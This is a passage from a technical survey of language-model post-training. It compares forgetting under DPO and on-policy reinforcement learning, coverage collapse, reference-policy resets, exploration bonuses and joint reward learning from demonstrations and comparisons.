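Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, observed a more severe loss in a reasoning model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long worked solutions that led to correct answers, then applied DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. After DPO, the model often repeated itself or kept reconsidering its approach without giving a final answer.

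| Test | No answer after SFT | No answer after DPO | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.2% | 6.4% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 5.4% | 31.8% | 51.4% | 41.8% |
| Planning (Blocksworld) | 1.8% | 93.6% | 12.4% | 2.0% |
| Following instructions in English | 1.7% | 90.9% | 76.6% | 6.3% |

Every demonstration ended with an answer, but here the policy lost that behavior. The comparisons did little to preserve it, because the preferred and rejected solutions both ended with an answer.

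The length of the solutions also mattered. Yin and colleagues tried DPO with long, medium and short solutions to the same questions. The share of English instructions without an answer fell from 22.4% with the long solutions to 4.0% with the short ones. But on AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of missing answers was higher with short solutions (60.0%) than with long ones (51.7%).

### Training on the model's own answers

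These failures come from training on fixed comparisons. Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh answers from the current policy (on-policy data), causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time. The tasks were following instructions, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The team then tested each model on the two tasks it hadn't been trained on, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tests, in percentage points. A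 negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
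| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the models were then less accurate on the trained task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two.

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, so the team removed them one at a time. Turning off the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each answer with others from the same group, learned less than GRPO but forgot little, with a largest average loss of 7.7 points.

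The source of the answers mattered most. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model generated before training still caused substantial forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass, supervised fine-tuning matched the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. The data therefore need not be perfectly up to date, but answers from the original model become too outdated as the policy changes.

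A basic property of probabilities helps explain this. For answers drawn from the current policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = 0$$

so if every answer earns the same reward, the updates cancel on average. Suppose a robot slows down at the rug in 90% of its attempts, and the reward does not depend on speed. About 90% of its successful attempts will also include slowing down, so reinforcement learning has no average reason to change the habit. But if the robot copies recordings in which another robot slows down only 20% of the time, supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards 20%, whether or not speed matters. The cancellation is imperfect in practice, because training uses a limited number of samples and changes to other behaviour can move the same weights.

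Chen and colleagues offer a different illustration, representing a policy's behavior as a curve with one or two humps. One hump stands for old knowledge, and the policy is trained to match a new hump elsewhere. When the policy had a single hump, it had to move away from the old knowledge, and reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of the original overlap, slightly more than the 0.64 lost by supervised fine-tuning. When the policy began with two humps, supervised fine-tuning lost 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the second hump and left the first largely intact. The team considers two humps more realistic for language models, but the simulation supports an intuition and does not prove how a large network behaves.

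Two other groups independently found that reinforcement learning forgets less. Lai and colleagues (2025) attributed this to how their algorithm estimates whether an answer is better than expected. The REINFORCE results count against that explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) linked forgetting to the KL divergence from the starting policy, but this link did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

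### Why the findings do not contradict each other

Fernando and colleagues trained on fixed comparisons and measured how well the policy still fitted its demonstrations, while Chen and colleagues trained on fresh answers and measured abilities that the models had before the experiment began. In the standard pipeline, stage one can damage what the model learned in pretraining, and an offline stage two can then damage what it learned in stage one.

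The rice example shows why fresh answers could also protect demonstrations. As the answer with three cautions became common, an online learner would often sample it, and the reward model would score it. If the reward model gave 1 point to the answer with one caution and none to the others, reinforcement learning would lower $\theta$ from the start, whereas DPO raises it. The probability of the demonstrated answer would then rise from 33% to 35%, the most that this simple policy allows. But a reward model trained on the single comparison might always give higher scores to answers with more cautions, and online training would then make the same mistake as DPO.

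Experiments by Jin and colleagues come closer to testing whether online training keeps the demonstrated skill. In their card game, reinforcement learning recovered some ability under the new rules but lowered accuracy under the rules used in the demonstrations. Their broader test with mathematical demonstrations showed no clear loss. A mathematics problem counted as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct. The average score went from 62.5% after stage one to 62.9% after stage two for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 51.0% to 50.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

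In both cases, however, the reward measured the skill that the demonstrations taught, so a model that forgot its mathematics would have received less reward. The experiments therefore cannot show what happens to demonstrated habits that the reward does not measure, such as a polite tone or a clear layout.

Training on fresh answers may not be enough to prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's second stage used PPO, which is online, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the resulting models did worse than the pretrained GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Some of this loss may have occurred in the first stage, because the comparison was with the pretrained model.

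### Forgetting is uneven

An average can hide much of what a policy forgets. Yin and colleagues found that the same training reduced accuracy by 1.2 points on school mathematics and by 70 points on English instructions. They would have seen only a small problem if they had tested mathematics alone.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* examines individual pairs of answers. After a model was trained on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, its average helpfulness margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228, but 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved. The largest losses were on the pairs where the model had been most confident, so strong early learning did not protect against forgetting in that run.

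With other data, the most confident pairs gained the most. In a dataset with a much stronger safety signal, later training on helpfulness raised the average harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. Training on honesty after instruction following improved about 81% of the earlier pairs, probably because the answers that followed instructions well also tended to be honest.

The conclusion can depend on how the results are averaged. In the strong-signal dataset, training on harmlessness after helpfulness raised the mean helpfulness margin from 0.62 to 1.23. But the model favoured the better answer more than the original model did on only 57% of pairs, down from 67%. The mean rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed smaller losses on many others.

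All of these runs used comparisons in both stages, so the exact patterns may not hold for demonstrations. A developer can check whether they do by tracking the loss on each held-out demonstration instead of the average.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to keep training on whatever the policy might forget. Ouyang and colleagues did this for abilities learned in pretraining by adding ordinary text to the PPO objective:

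$$J_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

They used $\gamma = 27.8$ and eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning episodes. Adding the pretraining examples reduced the performance losses on all the affected public tests, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well. Even a coefficient 100 times the default did not remove the performance losses, and it lowered the reward.

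InstructGPT's pretraining mix protects general abilities, but it doesn't include the written demonstrations. To preserve what the policy learned from them, a developer can add the demonstration loss to the DPO loss with a weight $\alpha$, much as the Atari agents kept expert moves in their replay buffer.

In the rice example, a small demonstration term solves the problem. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the demonstrated answer keeps a probability of 0.32 and the rejected one falls to 0.29. At $\alpha = 1$, the demonstrated answer reaches 0.35, but the rejected answer rises to 0.42, so the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. The policy has only one weight, so it can make the over-cautious answer less likely only by favouring fewer cautions everywhere. A larger network is less constrained, but a demonstration term that is too large can still override the comparisons.

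Before adding this term, Yin and colleagues had switched to shorter solutions in the DPO data and to a version of DPO that allows for mislabelled pairs. The table shows the effect of different values of $\alpha$ with both changes in place.

| $\alpha$ | Planning: no answer | Planning: accuracy | English instructions: accuracy | GSM8K: accuracy | AIME: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 4.4% | 66.4% | 87.5% | 15.0% |
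| 0.5 | 12.8% | 7.8% | 76.1% | 86.5% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 8.6% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.4% | 7.6% | 77.2% | 85.5% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 8.4% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |

The team chose $\alpha = 1$. The term greatly reduced the number of missing answers and improved accuracy on planning and instructions, but slightly lowered it on school mathematics. The drop on AIME from 15% to 10% is less certain, because it amounts to only three of the test's 60 questions.

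The team also stopped DPO from training on the opening words that both solutions in a pair shared. With all the changes, the model scored 12.6% on planning, 77.2% on English instructions and 51.0% on MATH. These scores were within one point of the results from supervised fine-tuning alone, but the AIME score was seven points lower. The changes undid most of the damage from DPO, but the preference stage added very little.

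Alternating updates offer the same kind of protection with less computation. In experiments by Fernando and colleagues, calculating both losses at every step increased running time by up to 58% for Llama-3-8B. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took little or no more time than sequential training, because each update used only one kind of data. MAXRIGHT also needs separate runs to estimate the lowest losses, though developers can reuse those estimates for different values of $\lambda$. It must also check both losses often. The team checked every ten steps in the main Pythia experiments. When they checked only every 1,000 steps, the policy swung between the two objectives and ended far from a good balance.

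Chen and colleagues found that one version of supervised fine-tuning causes little forgetting, but it needs new answers for each pass through the data and a reliable way to select the correct ones. A program can check an arithmetic puzzle, but for open-ended requests the developer must depend on raters or a reward model, whose mistakes then enter the training data.

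## Weak exploration: demonstrated behaviour the learner never reaches

A learner never picks up some demonstrated behaviour because it almost never tries it, so there is nothing to reinforce. This differs from forgetting, where the policy once showed the behaviour and then lost it. Brown and colleagues list weak exploration during training on demonstrations as one reason information goes unused. Preference training has a similar problem, because people judge only what the policy produces.

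### While the learner infers a reward

Practical versions of inverse reinforcement learning contrast the demonstrations with the agent's own attempts, so a narrow agent distorts the reward. Suppose the tea robot has four routes to the table, each with a score of 0, and the demonstrators always go round the rug. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of 0.25 and subtracts that from the demonstrated frequency. An agent that always crosses the rug produces a different update:

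| Route | Update using all four routes | Update using the narrow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Round the rug (demonstrated) | +0.75 | +1 |
| Across the rug | −0.25 | −1 |
| Through the dog's bed | −0.25 | 0 |
| Under the chair | −0.25 | 0 |

With the narrow agent, the route through the dog's bed keeps its score of 0 and now scores higher than crossing the rug. If the agent later tries that route, the next update lowers its score. The reward is therefore corrected one bad route at a time, and if the agent stops exploring early, most bad routes never receive a penalty. A neural network would give the untried routes scores other than 0, but those scores would be guesses based on the routes in its training data.

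The agent also has to reach the demonstrated route before the route's high score can have any effect. If going round the rug takes ten correct moves and the agent makes each with probability 0.5, it completes the route on average once in 1,024 attempts. Meanwhile, every update raises the route's score again, so stage two may start with a very large score for a route that the policy still doesn't take.

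Starting the agent from the cloned policy helps it reach the demonstrated states. But a good clone makes few mistakes, so it gives the reward model few bad trajectories to learn from. The agent also needs to make varied mistakes.

### What raters never see

Now suppose the robot goes round the rug in one of every 1,000 clips, and raters compare 500 pairs. The chance that none of the 1,000 clips shows the detour is

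$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so 37% of the time, the raters never see it. To have a 95% chance of at least one appearance, the developer needs about 1,500 pairs, or two hours of work at the rate in the Atari experiment. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million clips, the same chance would take 2,000 hours.

One appearance also provides very little evidence. A comparison shows the value of the detour only if one clip includes it and the other does not. If each clip independently includes the detour with probability $p$, a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of pairs meet this condition. Among 500 pairs, the expected number is about 1 at $p = 0.001$, 90 at $p = 0.1$ and 250 at $p = 0.5$. It then falls back to about 1 at $p = 0.999$, so comparisons provide as little evidence about a detour the policy almost always takes as about one it almost never takes.

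Collecting more rounds of clips doesn't necessarily help. If the first round contains no detour, the reward model gets no direct evidence that detours are good, so training doesn't push the policy to take one more often, and the next round probably won't contain one either. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress however many comparisons they received.

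### Measuring coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by how long a policy takes to produce a best response:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt $x$. The fraction is the expected number of samples until the first best response, so a smaller coefficient means better coverage. For the question about alcohol and tablets, the reference policy has a probability of 0.001 of producing the best response, which asks which tablets the user means, so that prompt contributes 1,000. A few such prompts can dominate the average. If the policy produces a best response with probability 0.5 on 99 prompts and 0.001 on one, the coefficient is about 12.

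The coefficient also limits what a developer can achieve by sampling alone. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward correctly identifies the best response, the chance of missing every best response is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi/N$, so 1,200 samples per prompt would keep this chance below 1% in the example.

Zhao and colleagues use a different measure, based on how well the reference policy's responses distinguish candidate rewards. It is the smallest $D^2$ such that, for any two candidates $r$ and $r'$ and any response,

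$$\frac{[r'(x,y)-r(x,y)]^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x',\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(r'(x',y')-r(x',y'))^2\big]} \le D^2$$

If two candidates differ by 1 on asking about the tablets and agree on everything else, the ratio is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. But if the candidates must also differ on common responses, the learner can use ordinary data to tell them apart, and the ratio is smaller. A rare response is less of a problem when its reward depends on features that common responses share.

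Using this measure, they prove that collecting feedback in two stages, with some new samples in the second, reduces the extra feedback that poor coverage requires. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with a KL coefficient of 1, the amount of feedback needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ is the larger of $D^2$ and $1/\varepsilon$. For $D^2 = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 1,000, whereas multiplying the two would give 100,000.

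### Why offline preference training needs broader coverage

DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same ideal solution, but Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs broader coverage to approach it. The condition they call global coverage requires

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

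for every possible policy $\pi$. One such policy always gives the same answer, so the reference policy must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. This is a very demanding condition for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ cannot be smaller than that. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

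Their counterexample has three answers, and the reference policy gives only the first two. Suppose DPO underestimates the reward of each of those two by only 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$. Probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which no rater has seen. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite. In a real language model, where no probability is exactly zero, an answer too rare to appear in the comparisons could gain probability in the same way.

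Reinforcement learning would sample the third answer and penalise it directly. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage is enough for a guarantee. The local coefficient never exceeds the global one, but Song and colleagues warn that it can still be exponentially large.

The online method in this analysis collects new answers but no new human judgements. The analysis therefore explains how online training avoids answers that the data doesn't cover. It doesn't explain how a policy could discover a good behaviour that the demonstrations contain but the policy cloned from them rarely produces.

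DPO can sometimes make such a behaviour more likely because it shares features with the behaviours that were compared. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers whose features lie on a line. In the tea example, these could be going round the rug, clipping its corner and crossing it. If raters see only the last two and prefer clipping the corner, DPO lowers the weight on touching the rug, which also favours going round. Starting from one third each, the probabilities can become 67% for going round, 24% for clipping the corner and 9% for crossing. The policy improves even though both compared routes become less likely. In the rice example, the same mechanism led to an answer with too many cautions, so the result depends on whether the trend in raters' preferences holds beyond the answers they compared.

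### Adding unlabelled samples to DPO

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues designed to fix the weakness in DPO, adds an explicit KL penalty measured on the policy's own new answers. It needs no labels for those answers and no separate reward model. The team tested it on summarisation, using Pythia models, and on general chat, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

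| Measure | Starting model | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model: GPT-4 win rate | – | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Summaries, 1.4B model: KL divergence | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8B model: GPT-4 win rate | – | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8B model: KL divergence | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

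The lower KL divergence supports the theory most directly. HyPO also gave better summaries, though PPO still had a higher win rate in earlier work with a similar set-up. On MT-Bench, HyPO only avoided the drop in score that DPO caused. The chat experiment trained just the last four layers, so training all of them might give different results.

### How new comparisons improve coverage

Collecting judgements on the latest policy's answers addresses the missing evidence more directly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that does this in rounds. In each round, the current policy produces pairs of answers, a rater or reward model labels them, and DPO fits a new policy. The loss uses the original reference policy in every round. If the batches are large enough, each round brings the policy closer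 to the target, so its next answers provide more useful comparisons.

They prove this for policies whose log-probabilities, relative to the reference policy, are weighted sums of fixed features. Let $C$ be a coverage coefficient for those features, $R$ a limit on the size of the weights and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error in them. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the numbers of comparisons are

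$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{on\text{-}policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900. Poor coverage hinders offline training at every level of accuracy, but on-policy training mostly in the early rounds.

On-policy training still needs about $C$ comparisons in its first batch, which comes from the starting policy. New comparisons thus make a behaviour easier to learn once the policy has produced it a few times, but they don't supply the first examples, whereas demonstrations can.

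A chat experiment used a reward model instead of human raters to label answers. The starting Llama model scored 32.0% on AlpacaEval, and three passes of offline DPO raised this to 41.3%. On-policy DPO scored 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, so it beat offline DPO only once the policy had supplied new data. On summarisation, on-policy DPO also kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and then declined.

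### When reward rises but the best response disappears

Even a policy that starts with good coverage can lose it. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on, and call the failure coverage collapse.

One of their examples has a single prompt and 102 possible responses. The best earns 1 point, the second best earns 0.8, and the other 100 earn nothing. The starting model gives the best response a probability of 1/16 and the second best 1/3. The policy has a separate weight $\theta_i$ for each response, and without a KL penalty, the gradient for that weight is

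$$\pi(i)\big(r(i) - J(\pi)\big)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average reward, 0.329 at the start. The update is therefore 0.042 for the best response and 0.157 for the second best. The second-best response has a smaller advantage over the average, but the policy produces it five times as often.

After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.356, but the probability of the best response falls from 6.25% to 6.16%. Its weight has risen, but the second-best response's weight has risen more. With the KL penalty the team used, the best response falls below 4% after ten steps, while the average reward reaches 0.60. Later, most of the probability is on the second-best response, and the best one is so rare that its updates are tiny. The reward then stays almost flat for a long time.

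The penalty fails because it cannot be both strong enough to protect the best response early on and weak enough to let the policy reach it. The theorem uses a similar example in which the best response earns 1, the second best earns $1-3\varepsilon$, and the starting model gives the second best twice the probability of the best. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, the final policy must give the best response a probability of at least 2/3, which is at least twice that of the second best. The ratio between them must therefore change by a factor of 4. From the closed-form solution of the penalised objective, this requires

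$$e^{3\varepsilon/\beta} \ge 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta \le \frac{3\varepsilon}{\ln 4}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the largest possible $\beta$ is about 0.002. Even if the best response became a thousand times rarer, the penalty would add only 0.015 to its effective reward.

The theorem says that if REINFORCE comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward by step $T$ and stays there, then at some earlier step $t$ the coverage coefficient satisfies

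$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t} > \tfrac{1}{7}\,e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, at most 0.2. The coefficient starts at only 6, and the average reward rises throughout the collapse. The result holds for any strength of penalty, and with exact gradients instead of noisy samples.

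The formula grows extremely fast as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the coefficient exceeds 10 billion and training takes at least 57 billion steps at the highest learning rate. But the second-best response then earns 0.9997, so the collapse lowers the reward by only 0.0003 points. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula guarantees only that the coefficient exceeds 1.7, which was already true at the start. The example with rewards of 1 and 0.8 is therefore better evidence of a practical problem. In that example, REINFORCE needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99, while sampling 50 responses from the starting model and keeping the best would have found the 1-point response 96% of the time without any training.

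Keeping demonstrations in the training data can counteract this collapse. If the best response was demonstrated, a cloning loss with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda(1-\pi(i))$ to its update, which stays large when the response is rare. When the response has probability 0.001 and the average reward is 0.8, the reward adds only 0.0002 to the update, while the cloning loss adds about 0.01 at $\lambda = 0.01$.

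### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to train in rounds with a strong KL penalty and replace the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. A strong penalty makes each round easy to solve, because the target is close to where the policy starts. If every round reaches its exact solution, the policy after $t$ rounds is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(t\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

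where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. For the example with 102 responses, the team used $\beta = 1.28$, about 30 times the coefficient in the run without resets:

| Rounds | Best response | Second best | All others | Average reward | Fixed $\beta$ with the same solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 | – |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
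| 20 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The best response gains probability in every round. After 30 rounds, the policy is almost the same as the optimal policy under the fixed penalty, but it got there without a long period in which the best response was rare. In the experiment, the policy reached a reward of 0.99 in 2,911 steps with resets every 100 steps, and in 520 steps with resets every 10.

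Their second theorem allows for rounds that end slightly short of the exact solution. If $T$ rounds each end close enough to their target, then

$$J^\star - J(\pi_T) \le \frac{\beta\,\ln(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\pi_0})}{T}$$

where $J^\star$ is the highest possible average reward. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best response at least half as often as the starting policy did. "Close enough" is very strict here. For 100 rounds and a starting coefficient of 16, the KL divergence from each target must stay below about 0.00000002, and the promise about coverage then holds for at least 79% of prompts. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round. DeepSeek and Kimi, two developers of language models, have used resets in training, but the guarantees do not cover their full systems.

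These results show that coverage can collapse even when the reward is correct, the gradients are exact and the responses share no weights. The cause is therefore the way policy gradients weight common responses. But the team built the examples to produce this failure, so the examples don't show how often it occurs in real language models, where shared weights could either preserve a rare response or suppress it sooner.

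In the examples, the training algorithm receives the true reward of every response, but with human preference data, a reward model has to learn that reward from comparisons. If no comparison includes the demonstrated detour, the model may score it incorrectly, and resets would then help the policy reach whichever behaviour the model wrongly scores highest.

### What happens to the anchor on the demonstrations

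Resets also weaken the link to the demonstrations. After $t$ exact rounds, the policy is the same as one trained with a single penalty of strength $\beta/t$ for moving away from the cloned policy. In the tablets example, four rounds at $\beta = 1$ raise the probability of asking which tablets to 96%, but they would do the same for a formatting trick that a faulty reward model scored at 3.

The exact formula preserves the demonstrators' proportions among responses with equal reward, but real training only approximates it. Suppose training errors make the robot slow down at the rug 10% less often after each round. With a fixed reference policy, the penalty would grow as the loss accumulated. If the reference is reset every round, the penalty never measures more than one round's change, and after ten rounds the robot slows down only 35% as often as before. The penalty against the new reference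 policy then discourages a return to the old habit.

Kim and colleagues also object to resets, because repeating the update indefinitely puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the developer wanted a policy that balances reward against the starting behaviour. In their chat experiment, the AlpacaEval score of REBEL, a method with resets, rose from 40.8% to 43.8% over three rounds, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The decline fits the prediction but is less than one point.

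Their alternative keeps the resets and subtracts from the reward what the policy has already gained relative to its starting point:

$$\hat r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta_c\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

If each round is exact and $\beta_c$ is no larger than $\beta$, the policy settles at $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta_c)$, rescaled to sum to one. So $\beta$ controls the size of each round's change, and $\beta_c$ controls how closely the final policy follows the demonstrations. In the experiment, this version improved in every round and finished at 44.1%.

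The two groups disagree partly because they have different goals. Huang and colleagues want the highest reward, which is suitable when a reliable automatic checker provides the reward. Kim and colleagues want the solution of the original penalised objective, which is safer when the reward comes from a limited set of human comparisons. They also model training differently. Huang and colleagues argue that on-policy DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse, while Kim and colleagues prove that its coverage improves. The proof assumes that every round finds the exact minimum of its loss, so it does not cover the slow gradient steps during which collapse occurs.

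### Exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus gives the policy extra reward for behaviour whose value is uncertain:

$$\hat r(x,y) + c\,u(x,y)$$

Here $u$ measures uncertainty, for example by how much several reward models disagree, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the detour round the rug has probability 0.001, and the bonus adds 1 point to it alone. At $\beta = 0.25$, the best penalised policy takes the detour about 5% of the time. The next 500 pairs would contain about 52 clips of it instead of one. If raters dislike the detour, the uncertainty falls and the bonus disappears.

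The training algorithm still has to sample the detour before the bonus can reinforce it. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that any learner that samples answers only from the starting policy needs, in the worst case, about as many samples as the coverage coefficient. They add that methods with exploration terms often have complex and impractical objectives, and that on-policy training already brings large gains without such terms.

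Another approach is to choose in advance which behaviours people compare. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that represents every direction in the feature space. They prove that two rounds are then enough and that the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. But the method needs known features and a separate calculation for every prompt. The summarisation and chat experiments did not use it. Demonstrations could supply part of the fixed half, but they would represent bad behaviour poorly.

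### Starting from demonstrated states

Demonstrations can also provide starting points for the robot's own attempts. If going round the rug takes ten correct moves, and the robot gets each one right with probability 0.5, it needs 1,024 attempts on average to finish the route once from the beginning. The developer can instead place the robot at the state the demonstrator reached after nine moves, where it needs two attempts on average to finish. Once it has learned the last move, it can start one move earlier. If one success were enough to learn each move, the robot would learn the whole route in about 20 attempts.

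The same starting points make comparisons more informative. With one move left, half of the clips complete the detour, so in about 250 of 500 pairs a rater sees one clip that completes it and one that doesn't. For a language model, the developer could supply the first part of a demonstrated answer and have the model write several endings.

Support for this approach is mainly theoretical in this setting. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Shani, Efroni and Mannor, whose guarantee for a related algorithm relies on restarting episodes from a distribution that covers the states an optimal policy visits. Demonstrations provide such a distribution only if the demonstrators visited those states. Restarting is simple in a simulator, but a person may have to reposition a real robot by hand. The developer must also continue training until the robot can complete the task from its normal starting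 point, because a policy trained only on the final part of the task may never learn to reach it.

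## Learning one reward from both kinds of feedback at once

A pipeline loses what it learned from demonstrations when its second stage ignores them, and it leaves information unused when its reward model never trains on them. Joint learning addresses both problems by fitting one reward to demonstrations and comparisons in the same optimisation. Two recent methods, LEOPARD (Brown and colleagues) and Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF; Li and colleagues), do this with neural networks. Both treat each piece of feedback as a noisy choice guided by one reward, as Jeon and colleagues do. Demonstrations are harder to model than comparisons because the person could have chosen any possible trajectory.

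### Earlier attempts

Researchers had already tried several ways around this difficulty. In 2019, a team led by Daniel Brown started from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. They cut clips from the recordings and used the rankings to label one clip in each pair as better, which turned the demonstrations into ordinary comparisons. This gave good results, but it captures only the differences between demonstrations. If every demonstrator keeps the tea upright, the rankings contain no evidence that spilling it is bad.

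Mehta and Losey's method, which also learns from physical corrections to a robot arm, compares each demonstration with slightly altered copies of it. The method needs a model of how the arm's joints move, so it works only in robotics. The comparisons teach the learner that a demonstration is better than similar trajectories, but not that it is better than most others.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied how to combine conflicting sources of reward information. Their method finds rewards that fit the comparisons, samples trajectories that suit those rewards, and then applies inverse reinforcement learning. It needs a lot of computation and works only with linear rewards in environments small enough to list every state.

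The closest predecessor to LEOPARD is adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), which Taranovic and colleagues published in 2022. In adversarial imitation, one network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the agent learns to make the two hard to tell apart. AILP adds a loss for preference comparisons.

### LEOPARD: feedback as orderings

LEOPARD replaces the set of all possible trajectories with the trajectories that the learner has actually observed. It turns each piece of feedback into a partial ordering, a list of which trajectories are better than which others. A partial ordering can leave some pairs unranked. The probability of the feedback is then

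$$P(\mathcal{C}\mid\theta)=\prod_{j}\prod_{i}\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k:\,\tau_k <_j \tau_i}\exp\big(\beta_j\,[R_\theta(\tau_k)-R_\theta(\tau_i)]\big)}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the collection of orderings, $<_j$ is one of them, and $\beta_j$ is the rationality coefficient for that piece of feedback. Each fraction is the probability that a person would choose trajectory $\tau_i$ from the set containing $\tau_i$ and every trajectory ranked below it. A trajectory with nothing ranked below it contributes a factor of 1.

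A comparison ranks one clip below another, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. For demonstrations, LEOPARD ranks every good one above everything the agent has done and every bad one, a recording of what not to do, below everything the agent has done. If someone has also ranked the demonstrations against each other, LEOPARD adds those rankings to the same ordering.

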